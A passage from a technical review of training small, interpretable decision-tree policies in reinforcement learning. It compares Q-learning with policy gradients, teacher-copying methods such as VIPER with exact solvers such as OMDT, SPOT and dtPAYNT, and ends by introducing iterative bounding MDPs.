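A standard regression tree minimises squared error, so it splits between cells 2 and 3. This removes 99.5% of the error of a single leaf but does not improve the agent's choices. Both actions average 0.5 in the leaf for cells 1 and 2, so whichever one the agent takes is wrong in one of those cells and loses 1 there, or 0.25 on average over the four cells. Splitting between cells 1 and 2 leaves an error of about 133, because one leaf has to average cells whose values differ by 10. But right still averages more than left in that leaf (7.67 against 6.67), so the agent takes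 the best action in every cell.

The squared error comes mostly from the jump between cells 2 and 3, which raises the values of both actions equally and so doesn't affect the choice between them. A value-based learner can avoid the mistake by scoring splits differently. For each candidate split, it takes the average value of the best action in each leaf, weights it by how often the agent visits that leaf, adds the results, and subtracts the value of not splitting. The gain is 0.25 for the split between cells 1 and 2 and zero for the other two. *Conservative Q-Improvement* chooses its tests in much this way and still stores action values. Fitting the difference between the two actions' values would also work, since the differences are −1, 1, 1 and 1, which one split reproduces exactly. The example is therefore evidence against choosing tests by the accuracy of the values, but it doesn't settle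 whether the leaves should store values.

In practice, the agent has to estimate the values from noisy returns, and the useful differences are the small ones. With the same noise, detecting a difference of 1 takes about a hundred times as many samples as detecting a difference of 10. This makes the better split harder to find, though a policy gradient also has to detect the same small difference.

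A third leaf would also end the conflict, because the tree could then separate cell 1, cell 2 and the last two cells without error. The conflict matters only when the size limit leaves no room for both splits.

### A correct split that training moves away

The example compares only finished trees, but *Approximating a Policy Can be Easier Than Approximating a Value Function* (Anderson, 2000) shows the same conflict during learning. An agent starts in state 1 of a 13-state chain and has to reach state 13. Action A moves it forward in states 1 to 4 and backward in later states, and action B does the opposite, so the best policy switches from A to B at state 5. Each step carries a penalty of 1, except that entering states 8, 9 and 10 carries penalties of 7, 6 and 5.

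Anderson trained a neural network with one hidden unit on this task, once with Q-learning and once with a policy gradient method. The hidden unit computes an S-shaped function of the state number, and the output is linear. The network is equivalent to a soft tree with one test, since the hidden unit blends two constant outputs. The network can represent the best policy but not that policy's values, which change again beyond the point where the best action changes.

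Q-learning came close to the best possible total, about −28, after 33,000 trials, but then lost the solution. By trial 43,150 the network had shifted its only S-curve to predict the steep change around states 8 to 10 much better, but the agent now took the wrong action in states 5 and 6. The agent got stuck, collecting −1 per step until the trial ended after 100 steps. Q-learning kept alternating between the two configurations. The policy gradient method reached a near-optimal total fairly quickly and stayed there.

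Anderson had tuned the settings of both methods, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain why Q-learning failed with one hidden unit. It is more likely that the network was too small, because Q-learning solved the task with two hidden units, which learned roughly the two curves that the single unit had alternated between. Even with two units, the probability of the right action in state 4 was only 0.6.

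This is direct evidence that value learning can undo a good split to reduce its prediction error. However, Anderson designed the task so that the network could not represent the values, and warns against general conclusions about the two kinds of algorithm. The suggestion that an optimal value function is "probably at least as complex" as an optimal policy is more general, and close to Das Gupta's point about parameters. Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos also point out that methods that alternate between estimating values and improving the policy don't need accurate values for every state and action, only estimates good enough that the greedy policy improves on the previous policy.

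### The four-state chain

The best-known argument for training trees with policy gradients comes from the work of Silva and colleagues on soft trees. An earlier version of their paper, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Killian and colleagues, 2019), analyzes a chain of four states. The two middle states give a positive reward, and the two end states give a negative one and end the episode. The agent starts in state 3 and takes at most four actions, each of which moves it one state left or right. The best policy is to go right in state 2 and left in state 3, so that the agent moves back and forth between them. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to balancing a pole, where the correct push also depends on which side of a boundary the agent is on.

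The tree has one test, which compares the state's number with a threshold φ. If the number is at most φ, the agent goes right, and otherwise it goes left. With rewards of 1 and −1 and a discount factor of 0.95, a crisp tree can achieve three different returns:

| Threshold | States visited | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1.05 |
| From 2 to just under 3 | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 3.71 |
| 3 or more | 3, 4 | 0.05 |

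For the soft version, the best threshold is 2.5, halfway between the two middle states. The question is whether each training method moves the threshold there. Applied to the threshold, the two learning rules are

Q-learning: Δφ = α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ] · ∂Q(s, a)/∂φ

Policy gradient: Δφ = α Gₜ · ∂ log π(a | s)/∂φ

Here Δφ is the change in the threshold, α is the step size, and Gₜ is the discounted sum of rewards from step t onwards.

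To study the threshold alone, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues fixed the contents of the leaves. For Q-learning, each leaf held the correct values for its middle state, 3.71 for the correct action and 0.05 for the wrong one. For the policy gradient, the leaves gave the correct action a probability of 0.99. The researchers then added up the updates over an episode for every possible threshold and looked for critical points, where the total is zero or changes sign and training can settle.

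Q-learning had several critical points, only one of which was the correct threshold of 2.5, while the policy gradient had just one critical point. When the updates were summed along the range of thresholds, the policy gradient's curve peaked where the policy's value peaks, but Q-learning's curve had additional peaks. A tree trained by Q-learning could therefore settle on a bad threshold even though its leaves were already correct.

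A calculation with their formulas shows how this can happen. Suppose the threshold is slightly too low, at 1.9, and the test has a steepness of 10. In state 2, the soft tree then gives 73% of the weight to the wrong leaf, so its estimates are 2.73 for going left and 1.03 for going right. The agent goes left and reaches state 1. That state is really worth −1, but it shares a leaf with state 2, and that leaf's value for going right is 3.71. Q-learning's target for the move is 1 + 0.95 × 3.71, or about 4.52, which is higher than the tree's estimate of 2.73. To raise the estimate, Q-learning lowers the threshold further, which gives the wrong leaf more weight.

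The policy gradient uses the rewards the agent received. From state 2, going left brings a return of 0.05, and going right usually brings about 2.85 over the remaining steps. Averaged over many episodes, the update favours going right and raises the threshold towards 2.5.

Q-learning goes wrong here because its target uses the tree's own estimate for state 1, and the tree is too small to give that state a separate value. With the true value of −1, the target would be 0.05, and Q-learning would also raise the threshold.

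The argument is also weaker because it holds the leaf values fixed. In real training, visits to state 1 would lower the values in the leaf it shares with state 2, which could weaken the false target or create new problems. The analysis shows where a threshold could get stuck if leaf values are fixed, but it doesn't include a training run where this happened.

The published account is also inconsistent. In one passage, each method has five critical points, and the policy gradient's only true one is at about 2.19. In another, the policy gradient has a single critical point and a maximum at 2.5. The discrepancy matters little for the finished tree, since any threshold between 2 and 3 sends the same states to the same leaves. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues conclude cautiously that policy gradients are not always superior but are the more promising choice, because Q-learning has weaknesses even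 on a toy problem.

### What the benchmarks compare

Because of that analysis, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues trained all the trees in their benchmarks with policy gradients, using PPO, so the four-state chain is their only evidence for preferring policy gradients over Q-learning. The benchmarks instead test whether soft trees trained this way can compete with neural networks and still become readable.

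The tasks were CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot. The trees were full binary trees of depth 4 (16 leaves) or depth 6 (64 leaves), and the comparison network had layers of 256 and 512 units. Each configuration had five training runs. Once a tree had stopped improving, the training program added a penalty that pushed each test towards a single feature. At every iteration, it also made a crisp copy of the tree and measured the copy's performance.

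The best crisp tree scored 33.2% higher than the best network in LunarLander, the same in CartPole and 2.4% lower in Acrobot. In later tests by Marton and colleagues, the same kind of conversion lost most of the reward in CartPole. Much of this contrast is probably because Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues checked many crisp copies and reported the best, while Marton and colleagues averaged over runs. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that results varied a lot between runs and that a policy could have scored well by luck, since each score was an average over only ten episodes, but they consider such luck very unlikely for trees this small. The results show that a good crisp tree exists and that this procedure can find one, but a designer who trains a single tree shouldn't expect the same result.

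Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues also measured the loss from conversion on three prediction tasks that involve no agent. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which have a maximum of 1. C4.5 is a standard program for growing crisp trees.

| Data set | C4.5 tree | Soft tree | Soft tree made crisp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe endgames | 0.851 | 0.769 | 0.658 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.926 | 0.991 | 0.795 |
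| Caesarean sections | 0.503 | 0.608 | 0.614 |

Converting the soft tree to a crisp one lowered the score by 0.11 in tic-tac-toe and by 0.20 in the cancer data. In the cancer data, the soft tree had beaten C4.5, but the crisp tree fell well below it. These losses come from training one model and using another, not from reinforcement learning, and a soft tree trained with Q-learning would face the same problem.

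Silva and colleagues later added a user study and two harder tasks, tracking wildfires with a drone and a small battle in the computer game StarCraft II. When they varied the size of the models, the best soft trees had two leaves in CartPole, eight in the StarCraft task and 32 in LunarLander and wildfire tracking. The researchers judged the trees at least competitive with networks and less sensitive to size. In CartPole and LunarLander, though, the best network had no hidden layer, and tasks that a single layer of weights can solve are a weak test of how a tight size limit affects learning.

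### The same leaves under two training methods

A tree whose tests never change divides the states into fixed groups, one per leaf. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) proves results for this case. Such a tree can represent the same policies whether each leaf holds one action or a value for every action, because any choice of actions for the leaves is the greedy choice for some set of values. If one method ends up with a better policy, the reason must be how it searches.

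Russo compares policy gradients with approximate policy iteration, a value-based method closely related to modern forms of Q-learning. It estimates the values of the current policy, switches every leaf to the action with the highest estimate, and repeats. Let ε be the largest difference in an action's value between two states in the same leaf, under any policy the tree can express. Then a policy gradient method that has converged loses at most 2ε per step, on average, compared with the best possible policy. Approximate policy iteration can lose at least

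γε / (4(1 − γ))

per step. With γ = 0.99, that is about 25ε, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

The proof of the second result uses a chain of states in which the agent can move towards a resting place with no penalty or take a penalty to stay where it is. Moving is always best. Each state shares a leaf with a twin where the penalty for staying is smaller by ε, but an agent can only start in a twin and never returns to one. Approximate policy iteration gives the two states equal weight, so it underestimates the penalty for staying for an agent already on its way. In a simulation with 200 states, the method found the optimal policy in its second round, then got worse and ended up cycling between two bad policies. The policy gradient method converged to the optimum.

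Russo also identifies two changes the value-based method needs: weighting errors by how often the current policy visits each state, and changing the policy a little at a time. The weighting alone isn't enough, but both changes together turn the method into a form of policy gradient. This supports Vos and Verwer, who prefer policy gradients because a small tree has no capacity to spare for states the agent never reaches. The advantage therefore comes from how the tree is updated, and a designer could apply the same kind of update to leaves that hold values.

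Russo cites some practical evidence for this from outside decision trees, in a series of programs that learned to play Tetris. Those that tuned their parameters directly for reward scored much higher than an earlier one based on approximate policy iteration. The better programs still chose moves by maximising a value-like score, so their advantage came from the tuning.

The theorem requires every leaf to have some chance of containing the starting state, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. It also doesn't account for errors from limited data or show how to choose the tests. The measure ε would be a poor guide to that choice, because in the four-cell example, with the values taken as fixed, ε is 1 for the split between cells 2 and 3 but 10 for the split that gives every cell its best action.

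### The reply from the value side

Russo's lower bound applies to one value-based method, and Q-learning can do better. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States*, study an optimistic version, which deliberately overestimates actions it has rarely tried so that the agent explores them. They consider K episodes of H steps each and a fixed division of the states into M groups, and prove that the total reward lost is at most of the order of

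√(H⁵MK) + εHK

apart from logarithmic factors. Here ε is again the largest difference in action values within a group, but only under the optimal policy. The agent takes HK steps in all, so the second term amounts to ε per step. The first term grows only with the square root of K, and its share per step shrinks towards zero as training continues. In the long run, the loss per step is at most about ε, however long the episodes are. The bound holds for any transition probabilities and covers learning from limited data, which Russo's leaves out.

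This result removes the strongest theoretical objection to Q-learning on a fixed tree. The growing loss that Russo found comes from a particular procedure, and careful exploration and updating can avoid it. However, like Russo's theorem, the result assumes that someone has already chosen the groups.

Q-learning also makes better use of data, because it can learn from old experience. Marton describes on-policy methods as relying entirely on data from the latest policy. In a fast simulator, this difference mostly affects computing time. But with a heating system or a physical robot, every step takes real time and a bad action may do damage, so a method that can learn repeatedly from the same logs may be the only practical one.

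Old logs contain many states that the current policy no longer visits, and a small tree fitted to all the logged data uses some of its few tests on those states. The designer can give such data less weight, but then has less data to learn from, so reusing old logs helps most when the tree has more leaves than it needs for the states the current policy visits.

Value learning also works better in some environments. In the benchmark that Vos and Verwer used for DTPO, the Q-learning network crossed the largest frozen lake far more often than the policy gradient network. Both were neural networks, so the result shows that Q-learning can be better at solving a task, perhaps because it explores differently, but not that it is better at finding tests for a tree with 16 leaves. A hybrid method can use evolution to find the tests, as in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making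 in Supply Chain Management*.

On the present evidence, it is a mistake to choose a small tree's tests by how accurately they predict values. The evidence against training small trees with Q-learning is weaker, since it consists of two toy chains and a theorem about a related method. The evidence against storing values in the leaves is weaker still.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of the existing comparisons isolates the effect of the training signal in a readable tree. Anderson gave both methods the same small model and the same number of trials, but tested them on only one task, which was designed to show a difference between them. The main comparisons by Marton and colleagues and by Vos and Verwer did not include a crisp tree of the same size that learned its tests by Q-learning.

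A decisive experiment would give every method the same class of tree (such as crisp trees with single-feature tests), the same leaf limit, the same number of environment steps and the same procedure for proposing new tests. One method would choose tests and leaf contents to reduce the error in the Q-values, and another would choose both to increase return by policy gradient. A third should keep the Q-values but choose tests by their expected gain, because the four-cell example suggests that this could remove much of the difference between the first two.

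Q-learning should be allowed to replay old experience, since that is one of its advantages, and a second set of runs without replay would show how much replay contributes. The tasks should include some where the best small tree is known, so that a low score can't be attributed to the size limit. Because trees vary so much between runs, each setting would need many more than the three or five seeds common in this field.

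The number of leaves would be the most informative variable to change. If Q-learning fails because a small tree can't represent action values accurately, its disadvantage should shrink as the limit rises from four leaves to 64, just as adding a second hidden unit solved Anderson's task. If the gap persisted in the larger trees, that would suggest the problem is the Q-learning update itself. If the version that chooses tests by expected gain matched the policy gradient even at four leaves, designers could keep action values in the leaves of very small trees without losing reward.

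## Whether copying a teacher costs reward

A tree with no size limit can reproduce every action of its teacher and earn the same return. A small tree often can't, but copying isn't necessarily the cause, because a small tree trained directly for return may also fall short of the teacher. Comparing the copied tree's return with that of the best tree of the same size shows how much return is lost by copying.

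In the four-cell world, a reader can find that tree by hand. The only useful tests are x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, and each of the two leaves can hold one of four actions, which makes 32 trees. But a frozen lake of 16 cells allows about ten billion trees of depth 3. Vos and Verwer (2023) presented OMDT, a method that can find the best small tree without trying them all, in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, before they developed DTPO. For OMDT, the designer has to supply the complete Markov decision process, including every reward and transition probability.

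### Counting visits instead of estimating values

A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of unknown numbers under linear constraints. The usual linear program for a Markov decision process has one unknown per state, the state's value. The policy appears only indirectly, as the action that achieves that value in each state. This makes it hard to add the kind of rule a tree imposes, such as "these two states must share an action".

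Every linear program has a second form, the dual, with the same optimal result. Here the dual's unknowns are frequencies. The number x(s, a) counts how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The program chooses these numbers to maximise

Σₛ Σₐ x(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to one constraint for every state s:

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σₛ′ Σₐ P(s | s′, a) x(s′, a)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a) is the probability that action a leads from s′ to s. The left side counts the actions the agent takes in s, and the right side counts its arrivals in s, either at the start or from another state. The constraint makes the two equal, so the solution can't include reward from a state the agent can't reach.

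In the four-cell world, for example, the agent starts in each cell with probability 0.25. Under the one-test tree, it goes right from the top-left cell with frequency 0.25 and down from the top-right cell with frequency 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.4975, because it can start there or arrive from the left. The frequency for the goal is 99.0025. Only the goal gives a reward, so the return is also 99.0025.

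With frequencies, a designer can forbid an action by setting its frequency to zero. Vos and Verwer use this to restrict the program to policies that a tree of a given depth can express:

- Each internal node picks exactly one feature and one threshold.
- Each state goes left or right at each node, according to that test.
- Each leaf picks exactly one action.
- Each state takes the action of the leaf it reaches, and no other.
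- The frequencies obey x(s, a) ≤ M π(s, a), where π(s, a) is 1 if the tree takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise.

The last constraint connects the tree to the reward. If the tree doesn't take an action in a state, the frequency of that action there must be zero. If it does, the frequency can be at most M = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. This limit never restricts the agent, because all its discounted steps add up to M.

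### What the proof covers

The choices of tests and actions are yes-or-no variables, which makes this a mixed-integer linear program. Solvers for such programs track the return of the best tree so far and an upper bound on the return of any tree. They get the bound by temporarily allowing fractional choices, such as half of one test and half of another, which cannot lower the best possible return. The solver then divides the problem into cases and discards any case whose upper bound is no better than the best tree's return. Vos and Verwer count a tree as optimal when its return and the overall upper bound differ by less than 0.01%.

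The proof means that no other tree within the depth limit, using the same kind of test, earns a noticeably higher discounted return in this model from these starting states. The best tree within the depth limit can still perform poorly. For example, the best depth-2 tree for the 16-cell lake achieves only 67% of the possible improvement over random actions. The proof also applies only to the model, so another tree may be better if the real ice is more slippery than the modelled ice.

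If the solver runs out of time, it still returns the best tree it has found and the upper bound on reward. The designer then knows the most reward that a better tree could add. Neither VIPER nor a policy gradient method provides this information.

### Thirteen problems at depth 3

Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 problems. They gave VIPER a perfect teacher by solving each problem exactly and passing on the optimal action values, so none of VIPER's losses are due to a bad teacher. Each method had two hours to produce a tree with at most eight leaves. The table shows returns averaged over three runs, scaled so that 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is that of the best policy of any size.

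| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT | Proved optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozenlake 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozenlake 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | yes |
| Frozenlake 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| System administrator 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.92 | no |
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | no |
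| System administrator, tree network | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Traffic intersection | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | yes |
| Xor | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |

OMDT matched or beat VIPER in 11 of the 13 problems and proved its tree optimal in seven. In eight of the problems, its tree came close to the best policy of any size, so limiting the tree to eight leaves reduced reward only slightly in these small problems.

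The seven proofs show exactly how much reward VIPER lost. It lost none in three of the seven problems, 0.02 in the traffic problem, 0.12 and 0.29 on the two smaller lakes, and 0.66 in Xor. Where OMDT ran out of time, a better tree than the one it found may exist, so VIPER lost at least 0.49 on the largest lake and at least 0.62 in the antelope chase.

VIPER's wins on two problems are not evidence for copying itself. Its tic-tac-toe tree has depth 3, so it is one of the trees OMDT was searching through, and with enough time OMDT would have found it or a better one. OMDT's depth-2 tree scored 0.61, and a depth-3 tree can do everything a depth-2 tree can, so OMDT's score of 0.43 at depth 3 shows that its search was far from finished. VIPER found its better tree in only 21 seconds. In inventory management, OMDT was also well behind after five minutes, with 0.37 against VIPER's 1.00. Copying may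 therefore be the better choice when the problem is large and time is limited, even if matching the teacher is the wrong objective.

The loss on Xor, the largest among the seven proved cases, needs a different explanation. The agent sees a point in a square and earns a reward for choosing the right one of two actions, which depends on both coordinates together. Every action then sends it to a random point, so the student can't drift away from the teacher's states. The student also has enough leaves, since OMDT found a perfect tree at depth 2. The loss probably arises because CART grows trees greedily, picking one test at a time, and neither coordinate is much use without the other. A better tree-fitting program might remove the loss while still copying the same teacher.

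### Leaves for places the student never reaches

Vos and Verwer ran each tree 10,000 times and drew the paths to find the cause of VIPER's losses in the 12×12 lake, where each move sends the agent in the intended direction only a third of the time. The optimal teacher often travels through the right side of the lake, and VIPER's tree has leaves that reproduce the teacher's moves there. But the tree is too simple to follow the teacher's route, so its agent never reaches the states where those leaves apply. The agent spends its time on the left side, where the tree has too few leaves to steer around the holes. OMDT's tree uses its leaves on the left side and avoids the holes.

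VIPER can produce a tree that earns less than the best tree of its size, even though it collects states from the student as well as the teacher. One reason is that the teacher's early recordings stay in the training set. Another is that the teacher labels each state with the move that would be best if the teacher also made all the later moves. Suppose a fork leads to a short route worth 10 to the teacher and a long route worth 9. The short route has more turns than the student has leaves to handle, so the student always fails on it and earns nothing, while the long route needs only one leaf. The teacher labels the fork "short" however many times the student returns to it in training, although the best small tree would take the long route and earn 9.

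This is also why the theory of imitation guarantees little here. Vos and Verwer point out that imitation is guaranteed to perform optimally in the limit only if the student is as expressive as the teacher. DAgger's guarantee bounds the student's loss by a multiple of its error rate in the states it visits. More data can push that rate towards zero only if some tree of the permitted size agrees with the teacher in those states. If every tree of that size errs at least 10% of the time, an episode has 100 steps and each error lowers the total reward by up to 1, the guarantee allows a loss of 10 however long training lasts. The bound also compares the student only with the teacher, so it can't show whether another tree of the same size would earn more reward.

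Results at other depths fit this account:

| Problem | Method | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozenlake 12×12 | VIPER | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Frozenlake 12×12 | OMDT | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Frozenlake 8×8 | VIPER | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Frozenlake 8×8 | OMDT | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

On both lakes, VIPER's score fell when its tree grew from four leaves to eight. A larger tree can copy more of the teacher's actions and still earn less reward if the added actions help only as part of a route the tree can't complete.

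The reward lost by copying a teacher should disappear once the tree is large enough. Averaged over all 13 problems, OMDT's lead over VIPER falls from 0.15 at depth 3 to 0.07 at depth 4. Part of this drop is due to the solver, since deeper trees are harder to optimise in two hours, and VIPER was ahead in three problems at depth 4.

The 12×12 result may also depend on the set-up. In the DTPO comparison, which also allowed up to 16 leaves, VIPER crossed a 12×12 lake more than 60% of the time and nearly matched its teacher, which was a trained network rather than a perfect policy. That is hard to reconcile with the score of 0.19 at depth 4, even though the two scores are on different scales. The network may have learned a route that was easier to copy.

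### Alternating between values and trees

OMDT's main limitation is size, because the solver has to handle the whole decision process and the whole tree at once. *SPOT* splits the work into rounds. Each round computes the state values V of the current tree and then looks for the tree that maximises

Σₛ w(s) [ R(s, π(s)) + γ E[ V(s′) ] ]

where π(s) is the new tree's action and w(s) is a weight, in principle how often the current policy visits s. Because V stays fixed during the search, the states no longer depend on one another. For any candidate tree, the program can score each state separately and add up the scores.

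This also simplifies the search, because the program only has to branch on tests, thresholds and leaf actions, whereas OMDT's solver may also have to branch on variables for individual states. To get an upper bound, the program chooses the best remaining candidate tree for each state separately, which takes only a quick check of the leaves that state could still reach. Several processors can share this work.

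In the four-cell world, suppose the first tree always goes right. The two top cells then have a value of 0, because the agent gets stuck against the wall, while the bottom-left cell has a value of 99 and the goal 100. With equal weights, the best one-test tree for these values is "if y ≤ 1, go right; otherwise, go down". This tree takes a shortest path from every cell, so one round is enough.

*SPOT* proves that its rounds converge to an optimal policy if all the weights are positive and the trees are expressive enough to represent an optimal policy. The proof therefore doesn't cover the cases that matter most here, where no tree of the permitted size is optimal. In the same small world, if trees are limited to a single leaf, the values of "always right" make "always down" look best, with a predicted average return of about 98.8. The actual return of "always down" is 49.75, because the agent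 never reaches the goal from the two left-hand cells. In the next round, "always right" looks best for the same reason, and the method alternates between the two. This happens because each round chooses the best tree using the values of the previous policy, which the agent no longer follows. Russo found similar cycles in approximate policy iteration, which this method closely resembles.

In the experiments, only about half of the tree's parameters can change in each round, and the evaluations include some random actions. Both may help break such cycles. The method also keeps the best tree from all its rounds. However, the experiments give every state a weight of 1, so a state the agent never visits counts as much as one it visits constantly. This wastes some of the tree's capacity, a fault for which Vos and Verwer criticise VIPER.

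On a model of the FireWire protocol with 4,093 states, one round took the commercial solver Gurobi 11,528 seconds and the new search about 16 seconds on ten processor cores. For tic-tac-toe and the antelope chase, no method finished a round within about four hours. These times cover a single round, so they don't show how much faster the whole method is than OMDT.

The returns are less clear-cut. After an hour at depth 3, *SPOT* alone beat OMDT in five of nine problems and lost in four. At depth 4 it won seven. A second version, which starts from OMDT's result after five minutes, raised the FireWire score at depth 3 from OMDT's 0.05 to 0.64 but lowered the score in the antelope chase from 0.81 to 0.65. Another reported gain, of 506%, is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.003, which makes no practical difference. These results show how to find good small trees faster, but they don't measure how much reward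 is lost by copying a teacher, because the comparison didn't include VIPER.

### Exact copies and arbitrary teachers

Engineers who need a guarantee often let the tree grow until it copies the teacher exactly. The tool in *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) does this for controllers that another program has already proved correct. It keeps splitting until all the states in each leaf share an action, so the proof also holds for the tree. The tree earns the same return as the controller, but it can be very large. For the 3D navigation problem, dtControl's tree had 68 tests, while OMDT's had seven and earned the same return.

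Much of that size can come from arbitrary choices in the teacher. Ashok and colleagues describe a building with ten rooms and heaters in two of them. The original controller lists every safe action for each combination of temperatures, and a standard tree for the full list had 8,648 tests. When they used a simple rule to pick one safe action per state before building the tree, it still had 2,703 tests. They then let the tree-growing program choose among the safe actions, favouring those that were safe in the most states. The resulting tree was just as safe with only three tests. It also showed that the building needed temperature sensors in only two rooms.

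An optimal teacher can therefore be a bad model for a small tree even when an equally good policy would fit. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, found problems where some optimal policy fits into a tree of depth 2, but the optimal policy from the standard solver Storm doesn't fit into one of depth 5. A student that copied Storm's policy would seem to need a larger tree, even though a tree of depth 2 would be enough with a different teacher.

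In other problems, the small tree has to give up some reward, though perhaps very little. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a slippery maze in which the only optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. It steers the robot around a staircase-shaped section of the maze and chooses bad actions inside it, but this adds little to the average because the robot rarely ends up there.

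The program dtPAYNT finds an optimal policy in a set that contains every tree still under consideration. If even this policy is no better than the best tree so far, the program discards the whole set. If the policy can be written as one of these trees, that tree becomes the new best. Otherwise, the program divides the set and repeats the search on each part. In tests on problems with up to about 10,000 states, dtPAYNT performed about as well as OMDT on the smaller problems and found much better trees on most of the larger ones.

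The available tests also matter. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) describes a fruit-picking problem where the default tree had 15 layers. It reports that changing only the policy or only the tests was not enough. When a program searched over different policies and could test which type of fruit was most plentiful, it took less than a minute to find a small tree that picks the most plentiful fruit.

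### Mazes with shallow optimal trees

In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove that some mazes have shallow optimal trees. If a maze has k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions, there is an optimal tree whose depth grows no faster than log k + 2ᵈ. In two or three dimensions, doubling the number of obstacles therefore adds only a constant number of tests to a decision.

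The proof also gives a method for building the tree. In two dimensions, the designer extends the edges of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and adds two lines through the goal. The lines divide the free space into rectangles. Mansour and colleagues show that some shortest path always leads from the agent's position to a corner of its rectangle and then from corner to corner. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find the best route between the corners.

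The tree first locates the agent's rectangle by binary search, which halves the remaining lines with each test. It then compares the total distance to the goal through each of the four corners. Within a rectangle, these distances are weighted sums of the coordinates, so the comparisons are oblique splits.

The result doesn't fully support the paper's title if "interpretable" means that a person can read the whole policy. The theorem limits the tree's depth but not its number of leaves. With 100 obstacles, there can be about 200 lines in each direction, and so up to 40,000 rectangles. A patient reader can follow the roughly 20 tests behind one decision, but the complete tree is very large. The proof also requires that each move either works or leaves the agent where it is, so it doesn't apply to the frozen lakes, where the agent slips sideways.

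### Beyond small, known worlds

The strongest evidence that copying a teacher reduces reward comes from problems with at most a few thousand states and a complete model. Newer tools can handle larger problems. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) builds trees whose result is guaranteed to be within a chosen tolerance ε of the optimum. The paper tests it on 38 problems, most with 40,000 to 500,000 states. Thirty of the trees built with a tolerance of 0.01 had 15 nodes or fewer, and 18 had just one. A one-node tree always takes the same action, or a random one where that action isn't available.

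This method also starts from an optimal controller but copies only part of it. It drops states that the agent can't reach or where the choice hardly affects the result, and it can include several good actions for the same state. It then computes the finished tree's exact performance and tries again with more cautious settings if the loss exceeds ε. In one problem, several computers pass tokens around until only one is left. The older dtControl's exact tree for this problem had 1,317 nodes, but Kinská and colleagues found that every policy succeeds with probability 1, so no tree was needed. Their results suggest that copying a teacher does little harm if the designer ignores the teacher's unimportant choices and checks the student's own return.

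The need for a model is harder to remove. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) does without one, finding optimal small trees by running candidates one after another in a simulator. It skips trees that must behave the same as an earlier one. For example, if raising a threshold from 1 to 2 wouldn't change any decision along the path the agent took, the new tree doesn't need to be run. The method requires a simulator without randomness, a fixed list of thresholds and a fixed set of starting states. The number of trees still grows exponentially with the number of tests.

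For tasks with continuous states and random outcomes, the best small tree is usually unknown, and the evidence is less favourable to direct optimisation. For example, VIPER beat DTPO in more environments than it lost. This doesn't contradict the OMDT results, because a direct method can have the right objective but search so badly that a copied tree earns more reward.

Experiments on larger problems could separate these effects. They could use large finite models for which dtPAYNT or dtControl 2+ε has already found a near-optimal small tree. VIPER and the direct methods would learn from a simulator without seeing the model, all with the same leaf limit and number of steps. Comparing their trees with the known tree would show how much reward each method lost. Fitting some of the copies with an optimal tree-growing program instead of CART would separate the reward lost by copying from the reward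 lost by choosing tests greedily, which Xor suggests can be large. Using several equally good teachers for the same task would show how much the results depend on the teachers' arbitrary choices.

In continuous tasks, researchers could start from a copied tree and optimise it for return without adding leaves. Large, consistent improvements would show that the copied trees got less reward than trees of their size can. Hirota and colleagues saw such improvements, but in trees with linear formulas in the leaves. The same test on trees with plain actions in the leaves would be more relevant to readable trees. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because the optimiser might be stuck near its starting point.

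## Why learning the tests by trial and error often fails

Optimising a tree directly for return requires a good way to search for its tests. Topin and colleagues proposed leaving that search to the agent by making each feature test an action it can take. The agent then learns what to test by trial and error, just as it learns when to push a cart left. The designer can use any reinforcement learning algorithm to find the tree, including one that uses a neural network, and discard the network after extracting the tree.

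### Questions as actions

The method wraps the original problem in a larger one called an iterative bounding MDP. Its state includes the original features and a lower and upper bound on each, which record what the agent has established so far. At each step, the agent can take an ordinary action or test a feature, for example by checking whether x ≤ 1. An ordinary action changes the world, earns the usual reward and resets the bounds to each feature's full range. A test only tightens one bound and earns a fixed reward, ζ (zeta), which Topin and colleagues intended as a small penalty to keep the tree short.

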